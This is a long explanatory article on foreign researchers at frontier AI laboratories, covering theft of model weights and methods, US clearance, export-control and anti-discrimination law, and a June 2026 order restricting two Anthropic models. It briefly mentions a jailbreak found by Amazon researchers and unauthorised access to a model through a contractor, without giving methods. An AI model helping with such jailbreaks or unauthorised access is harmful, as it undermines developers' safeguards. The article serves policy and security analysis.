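# Foreign nationals in frontier AI research and sensitive national projects

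## Foreign researchers, frontier laboratories and national AI projects

A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, recruit worldwide. According to an estimate in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Governments now see these researchers' work as something rival states want to steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of frontier companies, reports that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two of them. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's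 *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

A government that wants the best AI models needs people from many countries, but if it wants to keep those models from its rivals, it also has reason to check who works on them. Policy papers often recommend both openness to foreign talent and tighter security. In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended measures to "attract top AI talent from around the world", which it listed under "promote", and tighter security at laboratories and data centres to prevent theft by adversaries, which it listed under "protect" (CNAS 2025). Both aims are sensible, but they conflict when a gifted recruit is a citizen of an adversary country.

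### Who counts as foreign

A foreign national is a person who is not a citizen of the country they are in. In the United States, the term covers both temporary visa holders, who may work for a limited period and often for only one named employer, and permanent residents, or green-card holders, who may live and work in the country indefinitely. Export-control law mostly treats permanent residents as it treats citizens. A naturalised citizen is a former foreign national who has acquired citizenship. A dual national is a citizen of two countries, by birth or naturalisation.

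These distinctions matter when somebody has to write a rule. A rule that keeps temporary visa holders away from sensitive work would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national with a green card and a mid-level job at OpenAI, whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. He is accused of planting a recording device in the company's headquarters, but the allegation remains unproven. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported the case in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (*Washington Post*).

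A rule widened to all foreign nationals would cover Alfozan. It would not cover a naturalised engineer whose parents live within reach of a foreign security service, though becoming a citizen does not make the engineer less open to pressure. A rule for naturalised citizens would not apply to a woman born in California to French parents, who has been French and American all her life. A rule for dual nationals would exclude her but let through most people who emigrated from China and became Americans, because Chinese law takes away the citizenship of emigrants who acquire another. None of these rules would cover a native-born citizen with no other nationality who sells secrets for money.

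### What there is to protect

Model weights come first on most lists of what AI developers need to protect. They are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves, from amateur hackers to states, could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that give the developer a reason to be careful.

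Fewer people can copy a model's weights than work with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, lists the work that needs systems with direct access to weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning it and studying its inner workings. Researchers can do much of this by submitting jobs to a server, without being able to copy the weights. In May 2025, when Anthropic announced stronger protection for its newest model, it described a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, one of more than 100 security controls mentioned in its *Activating ASL3 protections*. That month it also amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, to exclude two groups from the scope of the same security standard. These were insiders compromised by a state and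 "sophisticated insiders", roughly meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

Training methods are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A small team may hold a new method at first, but the engineers and infrastructure staff who put it into practice have to learn it too. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Junior staff can also get close to this work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence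 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) relays a Chinese news account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by tampering with code. Few details are public, so the case is weak evidence of anything beyond the access an intern may have.

Some staff also have access to unreleased models, which companies use internally before release and which are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. Access can range from a handful of people to much of the research staff, depending on the company and the stage of the project. OpenAI adopted a practice it calls "information tenting", under which employees could discuss its o1 model, while it was still secret, only with colleagues who had permission to know about it. The *Financial Times* reported this in 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarised the account. Contractors may have access as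 well. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor, on the day of the model's limited release. An insider can also misuse such a model without stealing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists weapons development and large cyberattacks among the possible results.

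Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Specialist teams usually run them, though outsiders also take part. The testers see whatever the model produces, and Just Security points out that this output may itself be export-controlled information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses both the benefits of giving outsiders access and the risk that evaluators who work for several companies will unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

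Research plans, the least tangible item, cover what a laboratory will try next, how much computing power it will use, and which ideas have already failed. Executives and senior researchers see the whole plan, and many more people see parts of it in slides and chat messages. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

A foreign employee might be a recruiter who sees nothing sensitive or an engineer who could move the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting every post in a laboratory into one of five levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of the weights. A ban on hiring foreigners treats all these posts alike.

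### Files and heads

A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers with no outside connection, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defence fails. No such limit can be placed on what a researcher remembers. Participants at a 2025 workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the idea behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Experts there ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the threat that worried them most. The group had only twenty participants, mostly security specialists, with one listed under AI research, and they were judging what an attacker could do rather than counting thefts.

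Stealing a model's weights also brings different benefits from stealing a method. Anyone with the right hardware can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this method before publication would have had no new model to run, but would have gained a lasting advantage in every language model it went on to train. Some methods stay valuable for years, but others only for the few weeks until somebody else discovers them.

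Employees who leave a laboratory take their know-how with them, even if the model weights stay behind, and this affects who should be let in. Barring newcomers keeps them from learning the laboratory's methods, but barring a researcher who has worked there for three years protects only later methods and puts someone who knows the earlier ones on the job market. Dividing the work so that nobody knows all of it would help, but it would also hinder research, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

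### Three settings that debate runs together

The government sometimes hires a laboratory to do classified work, such as adapting a model for an intelligence agency. Staff on that contract need a security clearance, which is a government decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level. With rare exceptions, only citizens can get one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that companies with no means of vetting their staff cannot bid for such work. Colleagues who work on the commercial model do not need a clearance.

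A government-run project differs in that the state directs all the work and chooses everyone involved. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. ClearanceJobs, a website for workers with security clearances, has imagined an AI version in which cleared professionals develop, test and monitor the systems as part of a government programme inside a highly secure facility. In such a project, a citizenship rule would determine who builds the models.

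Most of the foreign researchers in question do private research for companies that hired them under ordinary employment law, and the government has lately begun to treat that research as sensitive. Security scholars call this process "securitisation", and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the term to the events of 2026. By May every major American frontier laboratory had agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test its models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In June an order briefly barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models. In November Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat laboratory security as a national responsibility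 and stop leaving it to business judgement. The companies have also been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

An argument that holds in one of these settings often fails in the other. "Only citizens get clearances, so only citizens should do this work" roughly describes the rules for classified work. It applies to private research only if that research should be classified, which is the point in dispute. The Manhattan Project is a poor model for restricting private research because its managers were assembling a workforce from scratch, whereas a government that restricts such research today acts on a workforce that already exists and knows the methods.

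### Three positions, and what divides them

Supporters of exclusion argue that citizens of rival states should be kept from frontier models and the work behind them, because no screening can reliably identify those whom a foreign intelligence service will recruit or coerce. The broadest version of this position would exclude all foreign nationals. According to reporting by *The Information* that Just Security cites, Trump administration officials suggested barring foreign employees' access before June 2026, but objections from industry kept the bar out of that month's executive order.

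Supporters of vetting would investigate a person's background, contacts and conduct, and would investigate more closely when that person's access could do more damage. Nationality could prompt questions, but the decision would depend on the answers.

Supporters of retention see foreign researchers as central to the American lead in AI and want to keep them in the country by making them citizens sooner. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" and described foreign hires as a "national strategic asset".

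Mulligan's employer would gain from such a policy, so the claim should be checked, though this is no reason to dismiss it. Vetting can also be combined with faster citizenship, but exclusion doesn't fit with either. Whether exclusion makes sense depends largely on three factual questions.

To judge whether nationality predicts betrayal, one has to know how many foreign employees never stole anything and how many citizens did. A list of foreign spies is not enough. Even a real difference in rates might be too small to be useful if nearly everyone in both groups is honest.

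It may well be possible to do without foreigners on a classified contract that needs thirty people, but not in a whole laboratory.

The loss from excluding foreign researchers depends on where they go. If they join a rival's laboratory, they take their know-how to the state the rule was meant to keep out. If they take a job in London, or move to a less sensitive team in the same company, the loss is much smaller. Just Security describes China as the principal alternative destination for AI talent, and the case against exclusion is much weaker if that is wrong.

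The answers also have to be weighed against one another. Somebody could think nationality a poor predictor of risk and still favour exclusion if citizens could easily fill the posts. Exclusion could also be a mistake in the eyes of somebody who thinks nationality a fairly good predictor, because the people turned away would go to work in China.

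## The rules on who may see controlled technology and secrets

American law already contains both nationality rules and individual vetting, and which applies to a researcher depends mostly on the legal status of the information. A person needs a clearance to see classified information, and getting one almost always requires being a citizen and passing an investigation. Technology that a company developed for itself may fall under export controls if it appears on a government list, and access then depends on citizenship and residence. Most of the knowledge in a frontier laboratory, however, is trade secrets that are neither classified nor listed, and a company that wants to keep these from its foreign staff must take anti-discrimination laws into account.

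### Clearances

The basic rule comes from the 1995 text of *Executive Order 12968*, which later presidents have amended. An agency may clear only citizens, only after an investigation, and only for information they need for a particular job. The person's history must "affirmatively" indicate loyalty, honesty and sound judgement, along with "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so a candidate can fail even if nobody has found misconduct.

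The 1995 order also prohibits discrimination by national origin. An agency that turns someone down normally gives them a written explanation, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. However, the order creates no enforceable rights, and an agency head can waive the procedures by determining that they would conflict with national security.

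Non-citizens can get access to classified information only through a Limited Access Authorization. An agency may grant one to a foreign employee with special expertise, for a specific project or contract, when there are "compelling reasons". The employee may see only information that the United States could release to the employee's own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the employee's life. The Pentagon's rules for contractors also cap this access at Secret, the middle of the three levels of classification, and exclude nuclear-weapons data and most intelligence.

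The release condition settles many cases before anyone looks at the individual. The United States shares a good deal of classified information with Britain, so a British specialist on a defence contract might get useful access. It shares almost none with China, so even a Chinese specialist with a spotless record would be eligible to see very little. A green card doesn't help, because a permanent resident is still a non-citizen for this purpose.

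The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, issues its own clearances but judges candidates by the same criteria as the rest of the government. Its higher grade, the Q clearance, covers material up to Top Secret, including Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about designing nuclear weapons and making their fuel. Such information is classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. A specialist who tests whether an AI company's model can help design a nuclear weapon may need to know Restricted Data to judge the model's answers.

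### Judging naturalised and dual citizens

Those criteria are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Officials weigh thirteen subjects, including debt, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct, to judge the "whole person". Three of the thirteen concern ties to other countries.

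The list of what counts against a candidate under Guideline A, on allegiance, includes sabotage, espionage and sympathy with those who attempt them, but not a foreign birthplace.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, causes more difficulty for immigrants. It covers relatives, friends, business partners and property abroad when they create a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Officials are to consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Two naturalised engineers with identical records can therefore fare differently because one's mother lives in Toronto and the other's in Tehran. A candidate can answer the concern by showing that contacts abroad are casual and infrequent, or that ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that officials can expect the candidate to resolve any conflict of interest in its favour.

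Guideline B is based on the idea that loyal people can also be coerced, so a clean record only partly resolves the concern. The objection is that a candidate can pay off a debt but cannot choose where a parent lives. The guideline does at least depend on the candidate's exposure to foreign pressure rather than their citizenship. It also covers a woman born in Ohio whose husband has close family in Shanghai, and anyone whose flatmate creates a risk of foreign pressure, whatever the flatmate's citizenship.

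Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns conduct that favours another country. Neither holding a second citizenship nor using its rights is disqualifying by itself, unless there is an objective conflict with American interests or an attempt at concealment. Officials look hard at a candidate who hides a foreign passport, fails to use an American one when entering or leaving the United States, or takes a post in a foreign government. It helps if the second citizenship came from birth or parentage, or if the candidate exercised its privileges before becoming American. Since June 2017 clearance holders throughout the government have been able to keep foreign passports and, within limits, use them. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) called this a major change that had gone largely unnoticed.

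The same written standard thus applies to naturalised and native-born citizens, though naturalised citizens often have more to explain. Their original nationality is treated as evidence about whether they could be pressured, and they can answer it with other evidence. The citizenship rule usually excludes non-citizens before any of the thirteen subjects comes up.

### Deemed exports

A company can break export law without sending anything abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and know-how with both civil and military uses. In those regulations, *§ 734.13 Export* defines the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that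 machines run. A demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit can count as a release, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guidance for its staff.

In U.S. export law, "foreign person" is a narrower term than "foreign national". It means anyone who is not a U.S. person. Under the definitions in the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, the individuals who count as U.S. persons are citizens, permanent residents, and certain refugees and people with asylum. A company can show them controlled technology without an export licence, although some government work is restricted to citizens.

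For everyone else, a licence is needed when the technology is controlled and sending it to the person's home country would require one. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, official guidance from before 2013, say that the regulations do not govern hiring. A company may employ any foreigner with permission to work, and needs a licence only before releasing the controlled technology to them. The guidance also exempts published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A frontier laboratory's unpublished methods do not qualify as fundamental research, but secrecy alone does not make a method export-controlled, and the Commerce list has no general entry for techniques for training language models.

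The EAR treat a release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In an example BIS gives, a release to an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom is an export to the United Kingdom, even if it happens in Germany or the United States. Likewise, a Chinese engineer who became a permanent resident of Canada before taking a job in San Francisco counts as Canadian. The rule is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to whom a foreign intelligence service could pressure, since the engineer's parents may never have left China. Where a person's status is uncertain, BIS can decide which country counts by looking at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

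A person's employer can also affect whether a licence is needed. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not send controlled goods or know-how without a licence. BIS's guidance treats a former employee of a listed Indian organisation like any other Indian citizen. But someone on sabbatical from that organisation is still its employee, so teaching them anything subject to the regulations counts as teaching the organisation and requires a licence, even if the technology could otherwise go to India without one.

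Military technology falls under a separate code, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. In the text that CustomsMobile carried in May 2025, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a citizen of Haiti who later becomes a citizen of Canada, and who is Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Haitian under the ITAR. In February 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting citizenships that a person had given up, partly because the rule pushed companies abroad into breaking their own countries' discrimination laws, but the 2025 text still counted them.

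The ITAR's rule on past citizenships applies only to foreign persons. A former Chinese citizen who is now an American citizen is a U.S. person, so a company does not have to consider their previous citizenship.

The State Department has a policy of denial for some countries, which means that officials presume they will refuse an application instead of weighing it on its merits. Just Security notes that this policy covers Chinese nationals, and suggests that laboratories may need to keep them out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the State Department issued a rule in September 2026 clarifying its provisions on denial.

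The Commerce Department's approach to China is less uniform. In June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, set a policy of denial for exports to China of firearms and certain spacecraft technology, but case-by-case review for many other items. Nationals of partner countries can often rely on licence exceptions, but Just Security points out that Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

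Each application covers one foreign person. The employer submits the person's résumé, and officials assess the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it should not. They may attach conditions to an approval, usually through a technology control plan, which sets out the company's procedures for who may access which technology. Until officials decide, the employee must stay away from the controlled work. A researcher hired for one project could therefore spend months on something else.

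Regulators have not always used the power they have. In the June 2026 text, several of the best-known controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment do not apply to deemed exports, so those controls do not stop an American company from sharing the technology with a Chinese engineer in California. Other reasons for control may still apply to the same technology.

Newer controls on quantum computing and the most advanced transistors are stricter. They exempt most foreign staff who already worked for the affected companies on 6 September 2024. They also exempt most people hired later, unless their latest citizenship or residence is in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. A separate general licence covers existing staff from those countries who work on one transistor technology.

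### What the rule on model weights allowed

For a while the Commerce list had an entry for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The requirement covered every country. BIS reasoned that anyone can store and copy weights on ordinary computers, and that it would be hard to stop them from spreading after a single leak. It therefore adopted a presumption of denial for every application, though an exception allowed many exports to companies from listed partner countries without a licence.

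The rule kept American laboratories open to Chinese researchers, because its licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in one of the listed countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the list, which included the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and much of western Europe. A regular employee is, roughly, someone the company has taken on for at least a year.

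The exemption from licensing depended on the employer's nationality. A Chinese citizen in a permanent job at OpenAI could have worked with the weights without a licence. A French citizen doing the same work in the American office of a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in China would not have been exempt. The officials who wrote the rule considered the theft of weights an extreme danger, yet they left the vetting of regular staff to the laboratories. That is some evidence against the view that protecting weights obviously requires a nationality rule. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories' vetting was good enough, because the exemption also spared the government many applications from companies it wanted to help.

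The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. BIS formally repealed the rule eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal took effect on 19 November and removed the list entry for model weights.

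As a result, no entry written for model weights now restricts foreign staff's access to their laboratory's models. The government can still control a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A model's output can also be controlled technology even if the model is not.

### The weapons laboratories

Congress has gone further at the places where the government designs and builds nuclear weapons. Three of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) do weapons work. The law (50 U.S.C. 2652) already required a background review before a citizen of a "sensitive" country could enter their non-public areas. Congress amended it in December 2024 through the annual defence authorisation act. Since 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter those areas, or the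 non-public parts of the weapons production plants, without a waiver. The Energy Department can grant waivers person by person but must justify them to Congress.

The change replaced vetting with exclusion, although exceptions are possible for people the laboratories badly want. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had sought a ban across all seventeen laboratories, but Congress agreed only to the 2024 amendment, which left out the science laboratories such as Argonne, near Chicago. Much of the research at those laboratories is unclassified, and foreign scientists are a normal part of the workforce. Proposals for a wider ban have returned since. Congress revisits this part of the law almost every year in the defence bill, so an employer should check the current text before sending a foreign researcher to any of the seventeen.

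The ban does not affect most AI researchers, because they work in private offices. It matters when a company runs a joint project on a weapons laboratory's computers or sends staff there to test a model.

### The duty not to discriminate

A private company cannot simply copy these rules. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, part of the immigration reform of 1986, an employer with more than three employees may not dismiss or refuse to hire certain people because of their citizenship status. The law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not temporary visa holders. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

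Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least fifteen staff from discriminating by national origin, whatever the worker's immigration status. But the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination. It becomes unlawful under Title VII when it is a pretext for excluding people of a particular origin. A company that hired British visa holders but turned away Chinese ones would risk such a claim.

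Both laws have exceptions for national security. An employer may restrict a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General finds the restriction essential for doing business with the government. Title VII allows an employer to reject a candidate who has not met a security requirement imposed on the job by a statute or executive order. An employer may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but this does not permit a policy of hiring only citizens.

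The best-known dispute over these exceptions involved the rocket company SpaceX. Much of its technology falls under the ITAR, and the company had said in job advertisements and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued, alleging that between 2018 and 2022 SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to consider those who did. Export law counts both groups as U.S. persons, as it does citizens, so the department argued that the law gave SpaceX no reason to turn them away.

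No court decided whether that was right on the facts. SpaceX challenged the constitutional position of the administrative judges who hear such cases in a federal court in Texas, which put the proceedings on hold in November 2023. In February 2025, a month after the change of administration, the Justice Department moved to drop the case for good. Employers can infer something from the outcome about the government's willingness to bring such cases, but it did not change the statute or the export definitions.

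The law also protects Americans against employers who prefer foreigners. In 2021 Facebook agreed to pay up to $14.25 million to settle a Justice Department claim that it had reserved jobs for temporary visa holders it was sponsoring for green cards and had discouraged American applicants.

This means that a laboratory convinced it should exclude foreign researchers could not lawfully adopt a citizens-only policy unless a law, an order or a government contract required one. The government can impose such a requirement, and has done so for classified work. So the government largely decides whether to exclude or vet foreign researchers, at least when they are permanent residents or refugees.

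### Four employees in one laboratory

Four hypothetical engineers work on the same team at a frontier laboratory in San Francisco. Farhad was born in Iran and is now an American citizen. Mei is a Chinese citizen with a green card. Jun is a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa, and Harriet is a British citizen on the same kind of visa. None of them has another nationality that counts under American law, except that Iran may still consider Farhad a citizen.

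| | Farhad | Mei | Jun | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted trade secrets, including most model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology on the Commerce list | Yes | Yes | Licence if the item needs one for China | Licence if the item needs one for Britain |
| ITAR technical data | Yes | Yes | No, in practice | With State Department authorisation |
| Classified information | Eligible for a clearance | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Limited access, up to Secret |
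| Non-public areas of a weapons laboratory | Probably, as an American citizen | Needs legal advice first | Only with a waiver | With approval as a foreign visitor |

Export law treats Mei like Farhad, so she may see missile designs that Jun may not. But for a clearance she is treated like Jun, as a foreigner from a country with which the United States shares almost no secrets. The weapons laboratories also treat her as a Chinese citizen, and lawyers would have to settle whether her green card makes any difference before she travels there. If she becomes a U.S. citizen, she can be considered for a clearance the next day, and any parents in China would then be considered under Guideline B.

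The export rules treat Farhad only as an American, so he can see everything they control. If he applies for a clearance, investigators will ask about relatives in Iran, visits there and any Iranian passport. Having the passport would not disqualify him, but he might be refused a clearance for hiding it. Before going to a weapons laboratory, he would also do well to find out how the ban on Iranian citizens applies to an American whom Iran still considers a citizen.

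Harriet faces fewer obstacles than Jun, but more than she might expect. Since 2024 American companies have been able to share much military technology with Britain and Australia without a licence, under an exemption linked to AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact. But British recipients must be on a list of authorised users, which the exporter must check before each use of the exemption, according to DLA Piper (2026). Harriet's passport does not put her on that list. Her employer would probably have to apply for a licence, though the State Department has introduced faster processing for exports to Britain, Australia and Canada. If she had been born in Hong Kong and had once held Chinese citizenship, a release to her would also count as an export to China under the ITAR, and she would face the same policy of denial as Jun.

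Before hiring any of them, the company may ask whether they have permission to work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship. If the job involves controlled technology, it may also ask whether they are U.S. persons, as long as it asks every applicant for that job. If Farhad or Mei says yes, the company should normally ask no more export questions, apart from requesting proof of status. It has no export reason to ask Farhad where he was born. It may ask Jun and Harriet for their countries of citizenship and permanent residence, and for ITAR work it must also ask about past citizenships.

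Every employer in the United States has to check a new employee's right to work, and the employee chooses which of the acceptable documents to show. The Justice Department advises companies to keep that check separate from the export-control check. General Motors combined the two and required permanent residents to show foreign passports, and in 2023 it paid $365,000 to settle the resulting claim.

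A counterintelligence officer would most like to know about a person's relatives abroad, foreign bank accounts and contacts with officials. The government asks about these itself when it considers someone for a clearance. A private employer has no such routine authority, and if it asked only Farhad, Mei and Jun, it would give each of them evidence of discrimination by national origin. It runs less legal risk if it asks everyone who can copy the weights, including the engineer from Ohio.

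## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign person, on its staff or anywhere else, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without an export licence. If the four engineers had worked at Anthropic, Jun and Harriet would have lost access to both models that evening. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it turned both models off for everybody. The controls lasted until 30 June.

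### Release, letter and shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in April the company held back an early version from general release because it thought the risks too great. On 9 June it launched Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards against use in hacking. Government agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch, according to people close to the matter quoted in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times. A week before the launch, the president had signed an executive order that made testing of new models voluntary and avoided a licensing system.

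Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found what looked like a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with American officials, though by the same account his concerns were about frontier models in general. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

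The letter required an "individually-validated license" for any export of the two models "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg account reprinted by News Times (2026). It also covered deemed exports and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian living in Chicago on a work visa. Corporate accounts would not have identified them either, because an American bank may employ people of many nationalities. The company could, however, ask its own employees about their status. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

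### A letter to one company

The Export Administration Regulations allow BIS to control an item without writing a general rule, by privately notifying a single company in writing that certain exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to formally approve an "is informed" letter, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

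Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other was a regulation on items that might be diverted to military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

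Neither ground explains why the order covered the whole world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the regulation applies to a defined set of countries and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The ordinary deemed-export rule distinguishes between Harriet and Jun by country, but the letter did not.

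It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The industry relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

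Harvard Law Review expects the government to respond that access to an American model amounts to releasing the technology, because rivals can train their own models on its replies, a practice known as distillation. It doubts this argument would succeed, because the regulations do not treat sharing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with much effort.

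The objection is weaker for Anthropic employees who work directly with model weights. Harvard Law Review excludes them from it, since giving somebody the weights probably does release the technology. The government therefore had a stronger legal case for restricting a few foreign engineers than for cutting off customers, who made up nearly everyone affected. On 23 June one of those customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

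On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about the order's legal basis and whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

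### Whether the order covered permanent residents

Many accounts of the order say "foreign national", a term that normally includes green-card holders, and some go further. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), published in Fortune on the night, refers to the company's "non-citizen employees". Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), in Semafor, describes the order as limiting access to "US nationals".

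Lawyers who analysed the letter mostly use the narrower export-control term "foreign person". Harvard Law Review, writing after Bloomberg had published the text, reports that the order relied on the regulations' own definition, which excludes citizens and lawful residents. This is the best available evidence, and on that reading the order did not bar permanent residents or other U.S. persons from using the models. Lutnick added to the confusion two weeks later by referring to "foreign national employees" in his second letter.

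In practice, the order barred Jun, who was on a temporary visa, but not Mei, who had a green card, though both are Chinese citizens. Because the order applied according to immigration status, whether it barred an engineer could depend on how long the green-card queue was for their country of birth.

Anthropic stopped its foreign-person employees from using either model, according to Just Security. A *New York Times* report relayed by the German broadcaster DW said the order could also shut out the company's employees in Canada and Britain. Affected employees could keep their jobs and continue using Anthropic's other models, because the order applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But an engineer on a visa whose job was to improve Mythos 5 would have had to stop, or work on something else until a licence came through.

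Almost a week after the order, many employees still did not know the reason for it. Management's explanation changed several times, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Some staff first heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, while others heard that somebody had found a serious security flaw.

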